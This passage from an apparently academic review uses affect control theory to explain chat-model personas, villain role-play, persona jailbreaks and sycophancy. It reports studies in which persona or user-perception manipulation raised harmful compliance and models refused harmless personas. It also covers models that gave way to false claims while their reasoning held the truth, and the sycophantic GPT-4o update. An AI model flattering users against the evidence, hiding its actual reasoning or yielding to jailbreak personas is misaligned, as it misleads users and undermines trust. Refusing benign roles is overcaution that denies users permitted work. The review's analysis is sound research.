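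The average score fell by 0.43 from flawed but good characters to egoists, but by only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. Neither explanation fits this pattern well. A model defending the Assistant should do much worse on villains than on egoists, because villains are presumably further from the Assistant and deflection grows with the square of the distance. So should a model that avoids harmful content, because villains are the ones who set out to do harm. Models may instead have difficulty playing characters who put their own interests first, which is the opposite of what developers train an assistant to do.

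The results for individual traits weakly favour the content explanation. Deceitful villains lost an average of 3.54 points and cruel ones 3.33. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than aggression. If the model were defending the Assistant's goodness, it should resist cruelty at least as much as deceit. However, loyal characters at every moral level lost more points than cruel villains did, and safety training hardly forbids loyalty. Some traits may be hard to write or easy for a judge to fault.

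Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training are especially bad at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top as a general chatbot but 16th of 18 as a villain. However, the two models ranked below it, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, are not among those they single out for strong safety training. They did not compare one model before and after safety training, which would be much better evidence.

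Average villain scores were almost the same when the prompt said "you are playing" the character (2.60) and when it said "you are" the character (2.61). One might expect "you are" to encourage the model to accept the identity and "you are playing" to encourage only a surface role. Either the wording doesn't affect how a model holds an identity, or a fidelity score can't detect the difference.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives more support to the content explanation. It compares how faithfully models carry out tasks whose content they oppose with how faithfully they carry out others. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for the 8B version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 for the 70B version. A system prompt describing the model as a helpful assistant changed the gap by 5 points or less in almost all models. If the models were defending the Assistant, we might expect a reminder of that identity to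 strengthen the defence. However, post-training has already given these models the Assistant persona, so one line in a prompt may add little.

Models also refuse some roles that are not bad. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, report that a role-playing model called HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against demeaning stereotypes. Another refusal was about whether the parts of the profile fit together. In that case, a model objected that an accountant with no education was contradictory, and doubted that someone neurotic and disagreeable would have a stable career in accounting. These are isolated examples, but they show that a model can refuse a persona that doesn't threaten the Assistant's goodness.

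*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) compared three models playing a game's antagonist, with instructions to stay menacing and in character but respect a safety signal from the player. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B more often failed in the opposite way, by ignoring the safety signal, in 58% and 62% of conversations respectively. These rates are higher than ordinary players would see, because the study used simulated players and searched for situations that cause failures.

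Haiku's lapses were concentrated in conversations where players stepped outside the game or tried to control it. This looks more like a role ending when the user stops treating it as real than like resistance to a bad identity.

Qwen, which kept playing a villain when it should have stopped, was very poor at staying in role as a strict tutor when Ghate and colleagues tested it. It was told never to give students the final answer, but it clearly broke this rule in 83.6% of conversations. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a role fails where it conflicts with a model's trained defaults, which would be helpfulness for the tutor and caution for Haiku's antagonist.

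This hypothesis partly combines the two explanations, since being helpful and cautious is much of the Assistant's identity. Only a model that was maintaining the Assistant identity should be kinder than usual after a hostile reply, and none of these studies measured this.

### When the prompt changes who the user is

Jailbreak framing can also give the user a different identity. This matters for the model too, because in affect control theory, how good an actor seems depends partly on whom they help. By the simplified equation, a tutor's goodness rating rises from its usual 1.50 to 2.32 when they help a student, but falls to 0.39 when they help the bully. A model that maintained a good identity should therefore be more reluctant to help a user who seems bad.

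Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, altered the internal activity of Llama 2 13B, an early safety-trained chat model, to change how it perceived the user. The model answered harmful requests more often when the user seemed altruistic than when the user seemed selfish. Changing the perceived user had more effect than trying to directly change the model's tendency to refuse. For some perceived users, the model interpreted dangerous questions more charitably. When users merely described themselves as good, it helped them little and often made the model more likely to refuse.

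The model could have been judging risk without maintaining any identity, because a selfish person is more likely to misuse dangerous information. If helping a bad person makes the helper seem bad, the model should also refuse more of a selfish user's harmless requests. If the model is only judging risk, the user's selfishness should not affect how it responds to harmless requests. The changes to internal activity mostly affected responses to harmful requests, which favours the risk explanation. However, only about a tenth of the 100 requests in the test set were harmless.

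More recent work focuses on the model's own identity. Persona jailbreaks greatly increased harmful answers in the experiments on the Assistant Axis. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) describes earlier research in which negative personas made models considerably more toxic, while positive personas protected them only a little. Affect control theory could explain this difference if the model starts from the Assistant's identity. A kind persona has nearly the same evaluation as the Assistant, so adopting it changes little, but a cruel persona reverses which acts cause deflection.

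*Beyond Refusal Patterns* therefore proposes training a safe role into the model instead of describing one in a prompt. Training can also make a bad identity easier to evoke. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on an evil character complied with a malicious request when the request's framing suited that character.

### Obeying an instruction and changing identity

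Suppose the Latin tutor is told to become a bully and then mocks the student's next translation. The model may now have a bully's identity, which the mockery confirms. Or it may still have the Assistant's identity and be following the user's instructions, as assistants do. Both cases could produce the same text and low deflection, so a researcher can't tell from the mockery alone which identity the model is maintaining.

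Relabelling is a response to events that no act can repair, whereas a role prompt states who the model is, so not every adopted role should count as relabelling. A role prompt is closer to entering everyone's identity into Heise's program before the first event, as researchers do. Better evidence of relabelling would be a tutor that began to behave like a bully after students repeatedly treated it as one, even though nobody told it to change.

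*Persistent Personas?* offers a reason to doubt that a model playing a role is only following instructions. At the start of the paper's long dialogues, models with a persona followed other instructions less well than the same models without one. If a persona were just one more instruction, a capable model might be expected to follow it along with the rest. But instructions can also compete with each other, and that competition, rather than any change of identity, might explain the worse performance.

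If a model kept playing a role after the user withdrew it, that would more strongly suggest that it maintains an identity. But the antagonists that stayed in role despite a player's safety signal could have been obeying their system prompt, which still told them to be menacing, or continuing a conversation that was already full of menace.

Behaviour that the instruction doesn't specify is more informative. A user could ask the bully to help a student once and then continue the scene as before. A model that only follows instructions should return to the bully's usual level of cruelty, at an evaluation of about −2.2. A model that maintains the identity as affect control theory predicts should become much crueller than that, moving towards the bottom of the scale to offset the kind act.

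## Agreement with the user: identity confirmation or approval seeking

Users more often tell a chat model that it is wrong, or ask it to admire their work, than ask it to become a villain. Under affect control theory, a model that agrees with them against the evidence may be maintaining its persona even though it seems to have abandoned it, because deferring to others confirms some identities.

### Forms of sycophancy

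The Latin tutor could be sycophantic in several ways. It could concede that "amicus" is plural because the student keeps insisting. It could call a careless translation excellent. It could also endorse the student's view of themselves, agreeing after two lessons that they are a born linguist.

Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, divide sycophancy into uncritical validation of a user's factual claims, evaluations and feelings. Validation of feelings is harder to classify as sycophancy, since a tutor can sympathise with a frustrated student and still mark the mistakes. They add that human flatterers usually want something from the person they flatter, while a model's agreement comes from its training data and what its developers rewarded.

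### Two explanations of agreement

Developers usually train chat models partly on people's judgements of which reply is better. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that traced sycophancy partly to such preferences. The simplest form of this approval account predicts that a model will agree with the user whatever persona it has.

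Deflection control predicts that agreement depends on the persona. Suppose that giving way makes a speaker seem neutral in power (a potency of 0) and holding firm makes it seem fairly powerful (1.6). These two figures are illustrative, but the potencies of the identities below come from Shank and colleagues' raters.

| Identity | Squared gap after giving way | Squared gap after holding firm |
|---|---|---|
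| Virtual assistant (1.60) | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Chatbot (−0.07) | 0.00 | 2.79 |

On potency alone, at BayesACT's default setting, a virtual assistant is about 13 times as likely to hold firm as to give way, while a chatbot is about 16 times as likely to give way as to hold firm. A persona that is good but not powerful may therefore be maintaining its identity successfully when it is sycophantic. An expert has more power to lose by giving way, and a critic's job is to find fault, so both should confirm their identities by disagreeing with a mistaken user.

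The accounts also predict different responses to praise of the persona itself. A flattered tutor that is confirming its identity should correct for the praise by acting a little cooler than usual, though still kindly, like the nurse who seems a point too good. A tutor that seeks approval should stay at least as warm as before.

In Robinson and Smith-Lovin's experiment, people with low self-esteem preferred the person who criticized them. No published study appears to have tested whether a model's persona corrects a user who flatters it. Du and colleagues observe that users rarely flatter AI systems, since they have little to gain from it. This may be why researchers have concentrated on disagreement.

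Approval seeking could also depend on the persona. Someone who asks for a harsh critic may reward harshness, so training could teach a model to agree as an assistant and disagree as a critic. Evidence that agreement varies with the persona therefore counts against the simple approval account, but not against this one.

### When models give way

Early tests of sycophancy were short. According to Alnasser and colleagues, models in a 2024 experiment reversed about 46% of their answers when a user merely asked whether they were sure. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) and *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) extended such tests to several turns.

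Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who read each reply and answered it with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. In 100 conversations, the opening question assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another 100, the user asked for advice that rested on a stereotype. A model counted as collapsed if it asserted the false belief, or the stereotype as a general truth, in its own voice. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the model collapsed.

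| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The figures for false facts include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, but its verdicts matched a human annotator's in 88% of a sample.

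On false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 became less likely to abandon its remaining answers as the challenges continued. By turn 10, it had abandoned 34% of the answers it still held after turn 5. By turn 20, it had abandoned only 7% of those it still held after turn 15. If each challenge had slightly weakened the model's resistance, this rate should have risen. The model probably abandoned its weakest answers first, which could hide some weakening, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that persistent pressure eventually makes a model relabel itself.

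The models often gave way while their written reasoning still contained the correct position, as happened in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, depending on the model and the type of question. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Approval seeking easily explains this. Deflection control does too, because an employee who agrees with the boss may know that the boss is wrong.

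Both accounts can also explain why models resisted stereotypes better than false facts. Endorsing a stereotype is out of character for a good persona, and Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises it directly. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic. This fits both accounts too, since a kind persona would comfort an upset user and an approval-seeking model would placate one. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain some of the difference.

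Tang and colleagues gave the models no persona, so their results can't show whether a model with a critic persona would hold out longer. They also ended each conversation at the first collapse and scored positions on a scale whose highest rating was "firmly holds". A model that partly conceded and then became firmer than it was at the start would have received the same score as one that only returned to its original firmness.

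A short test can rank models quite differently from a long conversation. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the single message "You are wrong!" cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 131 to 49 and GPT-5.2's from 133 to 114, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 169 to 166. In the 25-turn conversations, however, a later Gemini model gave way most often. The model versions and questions differed, but how well a model resists one blunt contradiction may be only weakly related to how well it resists a persistent person.

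A model can also be conciliatory without changing its claim. Alnasser and colleagues collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to a single challenge. The models validated the user in 85% of replies but kept their original claim in 65%. A third of the replies contained an apology, and most of those still kept the claim. Validating the user while keeping the claim is warm and gives up little power, which suits a persona that is both good and fairly powerful. Approval seeking could also explain this behavior, if users like courtesy more than they dislike being contradicted.

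Some of these challenges attacked the model's identity instead of its answer. Models kept their claims 6.7 percentage points less often than the average for advice when a user said they were not qualified to give it, and 9.4 points more often when the user questioned their evidence. The drop after the attack on qualifications seems to count against deflection control, which predicts that a tutor whom a student calls a fraud will reassert its competence. However, a chatbot isn't a doctor or a lawyer, and saying so may be the honest reply to a challenge about health advice.

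### Changing the model's role

A better test keeps the model the same and changes its assigned identity. Barkett (*Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, 2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and decide whether to revise their own. He introduced one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. The trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, and the expert did so in 24%.

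The copies had identical training, so the simple approval account doesn't explain the difference, while deflection control predicts it. However, the labels also carry information, since a trainee has reason to think an expert's rating is better. The labels also stopped affecting deference when Barkett gave the senior label to an older, weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the junior label to GPT-4.1 nano. Both models then deferred about 75% of the time. If deference depended on the assigned identity, the labels should still have had some effect.

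*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and presented each with 4,950 opinions that invited agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more, but those models agreed less on average with a persona than without one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for agreement as a plain assistant and averaged 0.05 with a persona, where 1 would mean that it always agreed.

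This is hard to reconcile with a tendency to agree regardless of persona. But each persona's description included a communication style, so a confrontational critic could have been following an instruction to disagree. Shah and colleagues also scored agreement largely by matching keywords, which may miss agreement phrased in a character's own style. And agreeableness is closer to evaluation than to potency, so the study doesn't show whether weak personas yield to the user more than powerful ones of equal goodness.

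Changing a model's internal activity gives a similar but lopsided result. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) made two models agree less by steering them towards roles such as skeptic and judge, but steering them towards conformist roles did not reliably make them agree more.

A task can imply a role for the model even when no one assigns one. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models a description of the user's personality and circumstances, then had another model compare their replies with replies written without that description. When users asked for personal advice, the personalised reply was more accepting of the user's framing in only 27% of pairs (50% would mean no effect). In debates, the personalised reply was more open to the user's opinion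 in 70% of pairs.

If models simply sought approval, knowing more about a user should make them more accommodating in both settings, because they would be better able to please that user. Kelley and Riedl propose instead that personal details strengthen whatever role the task implies, adviser or peer. This fits deflection control reasonably well, because advising someone usually implies more authority than debating with them. But the two settings used different questions and measures of agreement. And when users asked whether they were to blame in a dispute, personal details barely affected whether the model accepted their framing, even though this task also casts the model as an adviser.

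### Changing the other person's status

Affect control theory also predicts more deference to powerful people. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models generally deferred more to users who claimed more expertise, although some did so mainly when uncertain of the answer.

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen gave three small models medical exam questions with a hint that endorsed a wrong answer. Accuracy fell most when the hint came from a board-certified physician, to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. The same hint from a first-year medical student lowered accuracy far less.

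Joswin and colleagues conclude that authority erases the correct answer from the network, because a probe could no longer find it after a hint changed the model's choice. That would make the concession a change of mind rather than a social act. However, the models had to reply with a single letter, and the probe read the network's activity just before that letter, so it may have detected only the letter the model was about to write. In one example with written reasoning, Gemma worked out the correct physiology and then chose an option that contradicted it.

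Physicians are also right more often than first-year students, so deferring to them makes sense even without any concern for identity or approval. Role pairs are more informative when rank has less to do with knowledge of the topic. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had models play pairs such as a principal and a teacher, with one trying to persuade the other. Higher-ranking persuaders succeeded more often in all six models, but the differences were small. With GPT-5, they succeeded 18.2% of the time, compared with 15.7% for lower-ranking persuaders.

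Preference training can't be the whole cause of such deference. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), even a base Llama 3.1 model, which had no post-training, deferred to cited authorities. When several authorities backed a wrong claim, the base model deferred more often than any of the five models did to a single authority. All five also deferred more when the claim came after the question instead of before it. Neither approval seeking nor identity control predicts this order effect, which suggests that models give extra weight to recent text.

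### Mirroring the user

A model can also accommodate a user by becoming like them. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) had GPT-4o mini play users with strong personalities, such as "chronically cynical". Seven models played the chatbot in service roles, for instance at a car dealership, with no instructions about personality. Each model had 1,000 conversations of ten turns per side and completed a 50-item personality questionnaire before and after.

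The chatbots' agreeableness and conscientiousness shifted most towards the user's, with average correlations of 0.38 and 0.34 between the user's trait and the chatbot's change. Extraversion followed at 0.31. Imagination, or intellect, was somewhat more stable at 0.27, and emotional stability had the weakest link with the user's. When Xing and colleagues followed one model for 30 turns, it changed mostly in the first few exchanges and then levelled off. An instruction to resist the user's influence had no significant effect.

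A tutor that mirrors a sullen student matches the student's manner and becomes sullen. If the tutor is instead confirming its own identity, it treats that manner as a disturbance and chooses whatever act keeps both of them in role, which may be quite unlike the student's behaviour. With a pleasant student, mirroring and identity confirmation can produce the same friendly reply. They are easier to tell apart with a domineering student, because a mirroring model would become domineering too, while a good but weak persona would defer.

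Most of the results in *Chameleon LLMs* look like mirroring, and a persona that settles at a new level early in the conversation has not returned to its own level. One exception is that the chatbot became more agreeable the less emotionally stable the user was, with a correlation of −0.30. Anxious users mainly got a kinder chatbot rather than an anxious one. Deflection control predicts this for a helpful identity, such as a nurse soothing an anxious patient. Approval seeking also predicts it, but simple imitation doesn't.

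The questionnaires are a weak measure because a model that has just read a cynical conversation may give more cynical answers without having changed how it would treat the next user. Xing and colleagues also examined 600 real conversations with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini to estimate the traits of both the user and the chatbot. They found mirroring there too, but no link between unstable users and agreeable chatbots. They suspect that the dataset's filter for toxic language removed the users who would have shown this link.

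### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In these experiments, agreement changed within a conversation or with the prompt, but an update to GPT-4o changed it across ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

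OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company did not specifically test for sycophancy before release.

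The GPT‑4o case is the best real-world support for the approval account, since a reward for pleasing users apparently contributed to a model that pleased them too much. But it is not decisive evidence against deflection control. OpenAI explained in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update was also meant to improve the model's default personality. The training may have made the Assistant persona nicer and weaker, and the model may then have agreed with users because doing so confirmed that new identity. Approval would then explain how the persona arose, while identity control would explain how it behaved in each conversation.

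Training that changes a persona's warmth without rewarding approval helps separate these explanations. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used instructions that called for more empathy and reassurance while leaving the factual content of replies unchanged. The resulting models were still more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, and Tang and colleagues note that this was particularly so when users expressed emotion. This favours the view that agreement follows from the character a model presents. However, the instructions also called for validating users' feelings, so the training did encourage one form of agreement, and the models may have extended it to facts.

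## Agents with identity control built in from outside

Software around a chat model can supply a control loop that the model lacks. Several research groups have built systems in which a program tracks an identity or a mood and adjusts what the agent says or shows. These systems also give indirect evidence about the model itself, because if adding a loop markedly changes its behaviour, the model was probably not already running an equivalent one.

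This inference has limits. If a room already has a working thermostat set to 20 degrees, a second one with the same setting will change almost nothing. If the second one makes a large difference, the first may be missing, too weak, or set to a different temperature. Similarly, a program that keeps the Latin tutor strict could be supplying a control loop that the model lacks, or overriding one that maintains the obliging Assistant. The program must also change what the model writes, not only a number that the program keeps. Activation capping meets that condition, because it greatly reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks.

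### Choosing a reply by its EPA profile

Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory*, built an early dialogue system around Heise's equations. A network called DeepMoji, trained on 1.2 billion tweets, first estimates how well each of 64 emojis fits the user's message. The system then averages two people's ratings of the emojis for evaluation, potency and activity, weighted by these estimates. "I hate you", for example, is rated as bad and fairly powerful (−1.63, 0.85, 0.49). The system treats this profile as the user's act, and the equations give the profile of the best response for the two identities the designers chose. A second network writes the reply from the message and this target profile.

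The second network was the weak point. When the researchers chose the targets by hand, judges found that at most 27.6% of replies suited both the message and the target. In the full system, judges rated the emotional appropriateness of replies from 0 to 2. A network without the theory averaged 0.41, and four versions with it averaged between 0.39 and 0.59. Only the best of these, which cast both speakers as enemies, was significantly better than the network without the theory. The small difference doesn't show that the network without the theory already had a control loop, because the replies so seldom reflected the targets.

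Current chat models follow instructions about tone much better. Campos-Castillo (2026) writes in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* that scholars have already shown that responses informed by the theory are more situationally appropriate than ChatGPT's. The evidence cited is *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory*, in which Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues (2025) describe an animated life coach they built, called AvataRena. ChatGPT writes the coach's words in both conditions of their test, so the test compares two prompts.

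AvataRena also starts with DeepMoji, but uses only the most likely emoji. Heise's program Interact matches the emoji's profile to a behaviour and calculates the best response. The system then places that response in one of three bands on each EPA scale and converts the bands into three adjectives. If the response is high on all three scales, for instance, the system adds an instruction to reply in a "positive, empowering and energetic manner".

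The researchers had both versions write one reply to each of 1,480 questions that people had sent to counsellors. They fed each reply back through DeepMoji and measured how far its profile was from the target, a distance they call deflection. The average deflection was 14.76 with the added instruction and 24.07 without it. The share of replies with profiles closest to "applaud" or "cheer" was 30% with the instruction and 84% without it, so the instruction did change the tone.

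The result shows that ChatGPT moves towards a tone when told to adopt it, as measured by the same emoji classifier that helped to set the target. No person judged whether the replies were more appropriate. The measure also differs from Heise's deflection because it leaves out how the two people now seem, and it can be erratic. When one user feared that a boyfriend was cheating, both versions replied sympathetically and suggested therapy, yet one reply scored 2.4 and the other 26.6.

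The targets may be wrong, because five volunteers rated the emojis from 0 to 5, while Interact's scales run from −4.3 to 4.3, and the paper describes no conversion. A missing conversion could explain why a broken heart came out as slightly good and fairly powerful (0.43, 1.33, 0.72). Interact matched it to "grasp" and recommended that the coach "cheer", which doesn't suit heartbreak.

Lithoxoidou's later doctoral thesis, *"Yours Virtually", Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents* (2025), reports in its third study that AvataRena received higher ratings for emotional experience and social perception in live conversations with 161 participants. But the thesis combines affect control theory with two other psychological theories, including one about people's preference for those who resemble them, so the ratings are better evidence for the whole design than for deflection control.

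### A robot that shows the error

EmoACT is a system that uses the mismatch between identity and impression to decide which emotion a robot should show. In Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues (2025), in *EmoACT*, the robot is Pepper, a humanoid with a fixed plastic face. It estimates how the user sees it from the user's facial expression, gaze and distance, and from the user's choices in a story they tell together. With f for the robot's identity and t for this estimated impression, its emotion is:

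Evaluation = tₑ − fₑ + 1 + δ(tₐ − fₐ)

Potency = (tₚ − fₚ) − (tₐ − fₐ)

Activity = tₐ + fₐ

The subscripts stand for evaluation, potency and activity, and δ sets how much a mismatch in activity affects how pleasant the emotion is. The program compares the result with stored profiles for anger, fear, happiness and sadness. If one is similar enough, Pepper changes its eye colour and posture to match. Otherwise, it stays neutral.

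These simplified equations change what the theory predicts for negative identities. In Heise's equations, confirming a negative identity feels bad. In EmoACT, if we ignore activity, confirmation always gives an evaluation of 1, so a bully whose identity was confirmed would be mildly content. Corrao and colleagues designed the system only for positive identities and did not test negative ones. Their robot also compares its identity with how the user seems to see it, which is closer to Burke's theory than to Heise's.

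Each participant met Pepper with and without the emotions. In the first experiment, 14 people saw an emotion only after they made a choice in the story. They rated the emotional robot higher for agency, meaning abilities such as planning, but some found it frenetic and unnatural. In the second, 16 people saw emotions throughout and rated the emotional robot higher for both agency and the capacity to feel (p = 0.095 and 0.07). These differences are significant only because the researchers used a threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. Neither experiment found a difference in likeability or perceived intelligence.

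The study compared EmoACT with a robot that showed no emotion, so a robot that showed plausible emotions for any other reason might have done as well. EmoACT also implements only part of Heise's loop, because it displays the mismatch but does not choose an act to reduce it.

### Agents that reason by a psychological theory

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* supports the inference more strongly because it compares agents that run on the same language model, Gemma 2. The agent based on Festinger's theory goes through a fixed series of prompts at each step. It summarises its situation, lists three attitudes and three beliefs, and looks for a conflict among them and its behaviour. If it finds an important conflict, it proposes three ways to resolve it and stores the most plausible as a thought, which can influence what it does next. A second agent, based on Elliot Aronson's work,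 reacts only to conflicts that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent.

A third agent is based on Daryl Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. It determines what kind of person it is, what kind of situation it is in, and what such a person would do, without looking for conflict. The minimal agent has none of these procedures.

All four took part in simulations of classic experiments. In one, they did a dull task and then told someone it was enjoyable, for $5 or $200. In the human experiments, people who were paid little later rated the task more highly, supposedly because the money did not justify the lie. In another simulation, the experimenter told them they would have to eat a worm, made them wait, and then offered to let them measure it instead. The table gives the average enjoyment rating, on a scale from −5 to 5, and the share who still ate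 the worm.

| | Enjoyment, small payment | Enjoyment, large payment | Ate the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original studies | 1.35 | −0.05 | 80% |
| Festinger agent | 0.92 | 0.09 | 60% |
| Aronson agent | 0.77 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Bem agent | 0.94 | −0.02 | 86% |
| Minimal agent | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that the human-like shifts come from the added procedures and not from the language model alone. That seems right for this model in these situations, but the comparison favours the added procedures because the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the three theory-based agents reproduced the human results. For example, early agents treated the dull task as a mindfulness exercise, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding it tedious. They also explained in the Festinger agent's prompt that people usually rationalise what they have done instead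 of reversing it, which is close to giving the agent the expected result.

The Bem agent matters most for affect control theory because it reproduced the human pattern at least as well as the other agents without comparing anything with a standard. A model could therefore act consistently with an identity by repeatedly working out what a person with that identity would do, without correcting any error. The minimal agent's failure does not extend to all models, since GPT-4o, with no added procedure, shifted its view of Putin after writing an essay about him.

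### Tracking moods and repairing replies

Subaharan (2026), in *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics*, gave a small Qwen model a mood that persists between turns. A word-based sentiment program scores each exchange for valence, arousal and dominance. The new mood depends on that score, s, the current mood, m, and the speed at which the mood was already changing, u:

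u′ = μu + (1 − μ)(s − m)

m′ = m + u′

A larger μ (mu) gives the mood more inertia. If μ is 0.8 and a calm agent meets two hostile turns scoring −0.5 each, its mood falls to −0.10 and then to −0.26. A friendly turn scoring 0.5 then raises it only to −0.24. The program describes the current mood in the model's next prompt.

The test was a 25-turn conversation that became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. Subaharan ran each version five times and counted a recovery when valence rose above zero after its lowest point. With μ at 0 or 0.8, the agent recovered every time, and at 0.95 it never did. The version without a persistent mood never recovered either, but its valence stayed near zero throughout, so it had little to recover from and its result doesn't show that the added system is essential.

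The recoveries also came when the user became friendly. The system has no identity or normal mood to restore. With μ at 0, the equations set the mood to the latest score, so any effect must come from putting the mood in the prompt. Telling a model that its mood is low may well make its next reply gloomier rather than correct the mood.

A more complete loop appears in Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*. Their system keeps a character's traits fixed and tracks its mood, sense of purpose and stress on scales from 0 to 10. After each event, GPT-4o estimates how much these should change for someone with those traits. The model writes a reply using the traits and the updated state, and a critic scores it:

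Score = min(traits, (mood + purpose and stress) / 2)

Because the score is the lower number, a reply with exactly the right mood still fails if it contradicts the character's traits. If the score is below 0.6, a corrector rewrites the reply, using up to three successful past replies as examples, and the critic checks the new version.

Across five characters and three models, the average score rose from 0.73 to 0.92. Tracking the state accounted for 85% of the gain and the corrector for 15%. The trait score rose only from 0.95 with the plain models to 1.00, while the mood score rose from 0.57 to 0.98. The plain models' prompts gave a neutral mood whatever had happened, so much of the improvement may come from better information rather than control.

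By the thermostat reasoning, these models needed little help to keep their traits, at least in this test. This could be because they had some control of their own, or just because the prompt stated the traits. One exception was Lisa, an anxious and introverted journalist. When she won a major award, the plain model made her uncharacteristically confident, while the full system kept her insecure but happy. The full system corrected a flattering disturbance, which approval seeking would not predict, but the correction came from the corrector or the tracked state.

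The system also differs from Heise's loop in that it repairs a reply before the user sees it, whereas affect control theory predicts compensation in the next act. Someone who read only the finished conversation would see a steady character and none of the errors the critic had caught.

### Deflection as a limit on what a chatbot may say

Campos-Castillo proposes a similar check that uses deflection itself. The chatbot would generate several candidate replies, calculate the deflection of each, and avoid any above a threshold. For example, a romantic message from a chatbot "girlfriend" suits a "boyfriend", but should produce much higher deflection once the chatbot identifies the user as a child. The equations are public, so outsiders could check why the chatbot rejected a reply.

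Campos-Castillo also suggests using deflection to plan identity changes. Suddenly reminding users that a romantic companion is an AI may distress them, so the chatbot could move gradually from girlfriend to friend, then to personal assistant and finally to AI. The formula gives some support to small steps. A change of three points on one scale produces a deflection of 9, while three separate one-point changes produce 1 each, provided the user accepts each new identity before the next change. It hasn't been tested whether users would accept these identities.

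A threshold requires a standard, and choosing one is partly political. The Unitarian and gay congregations, for example, would have rejected different replies. Campos-Castillo notes that much of the existing data comes from college students and that the theory offers no way to decide whose sentiments should count.

A bigger danger is that a harmful act can have low deflection, because low deflection means only that the act fits the identities involved. In an example from Asghar and colleagues, when one friend tells another "i hate you", their system recommends a caring act, and the deflection is 17.09. Between enemies, the same message leads to a recommendation close to "bellow at", and the deflection is only 2.21. A program that rejected exchanges with a deflection above 10 would block the caring reply and allow the bellowing.

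A controller that minimises deflection therefore maintains a harmful identity just as it would a helpful one. If a jailbreak made such a system label the tutor as a bully, the controller would begin to correct any remaining kindness. Labelling the user as a bad person would also make the controller less likely to correct harsh replies.

Developers could reduce the risk by fixing the model's identity where users cannot change it. With a controller based on BayesACT, however, a user who kept treating the tutor as a bully might still gradually shift the controller's estimate of the tutor's identity. A separate limit on harmful replies would still apply after that shift if it did not depend on identity.

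## An experiment that could tell deflection control from its rivals

To test whether a model corrects its own persona, an experiment would have to disturb the persona by known amounts and measure the next few replies. Nobody has published such an experiment for chat models. This section proposes one, and its numbers are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

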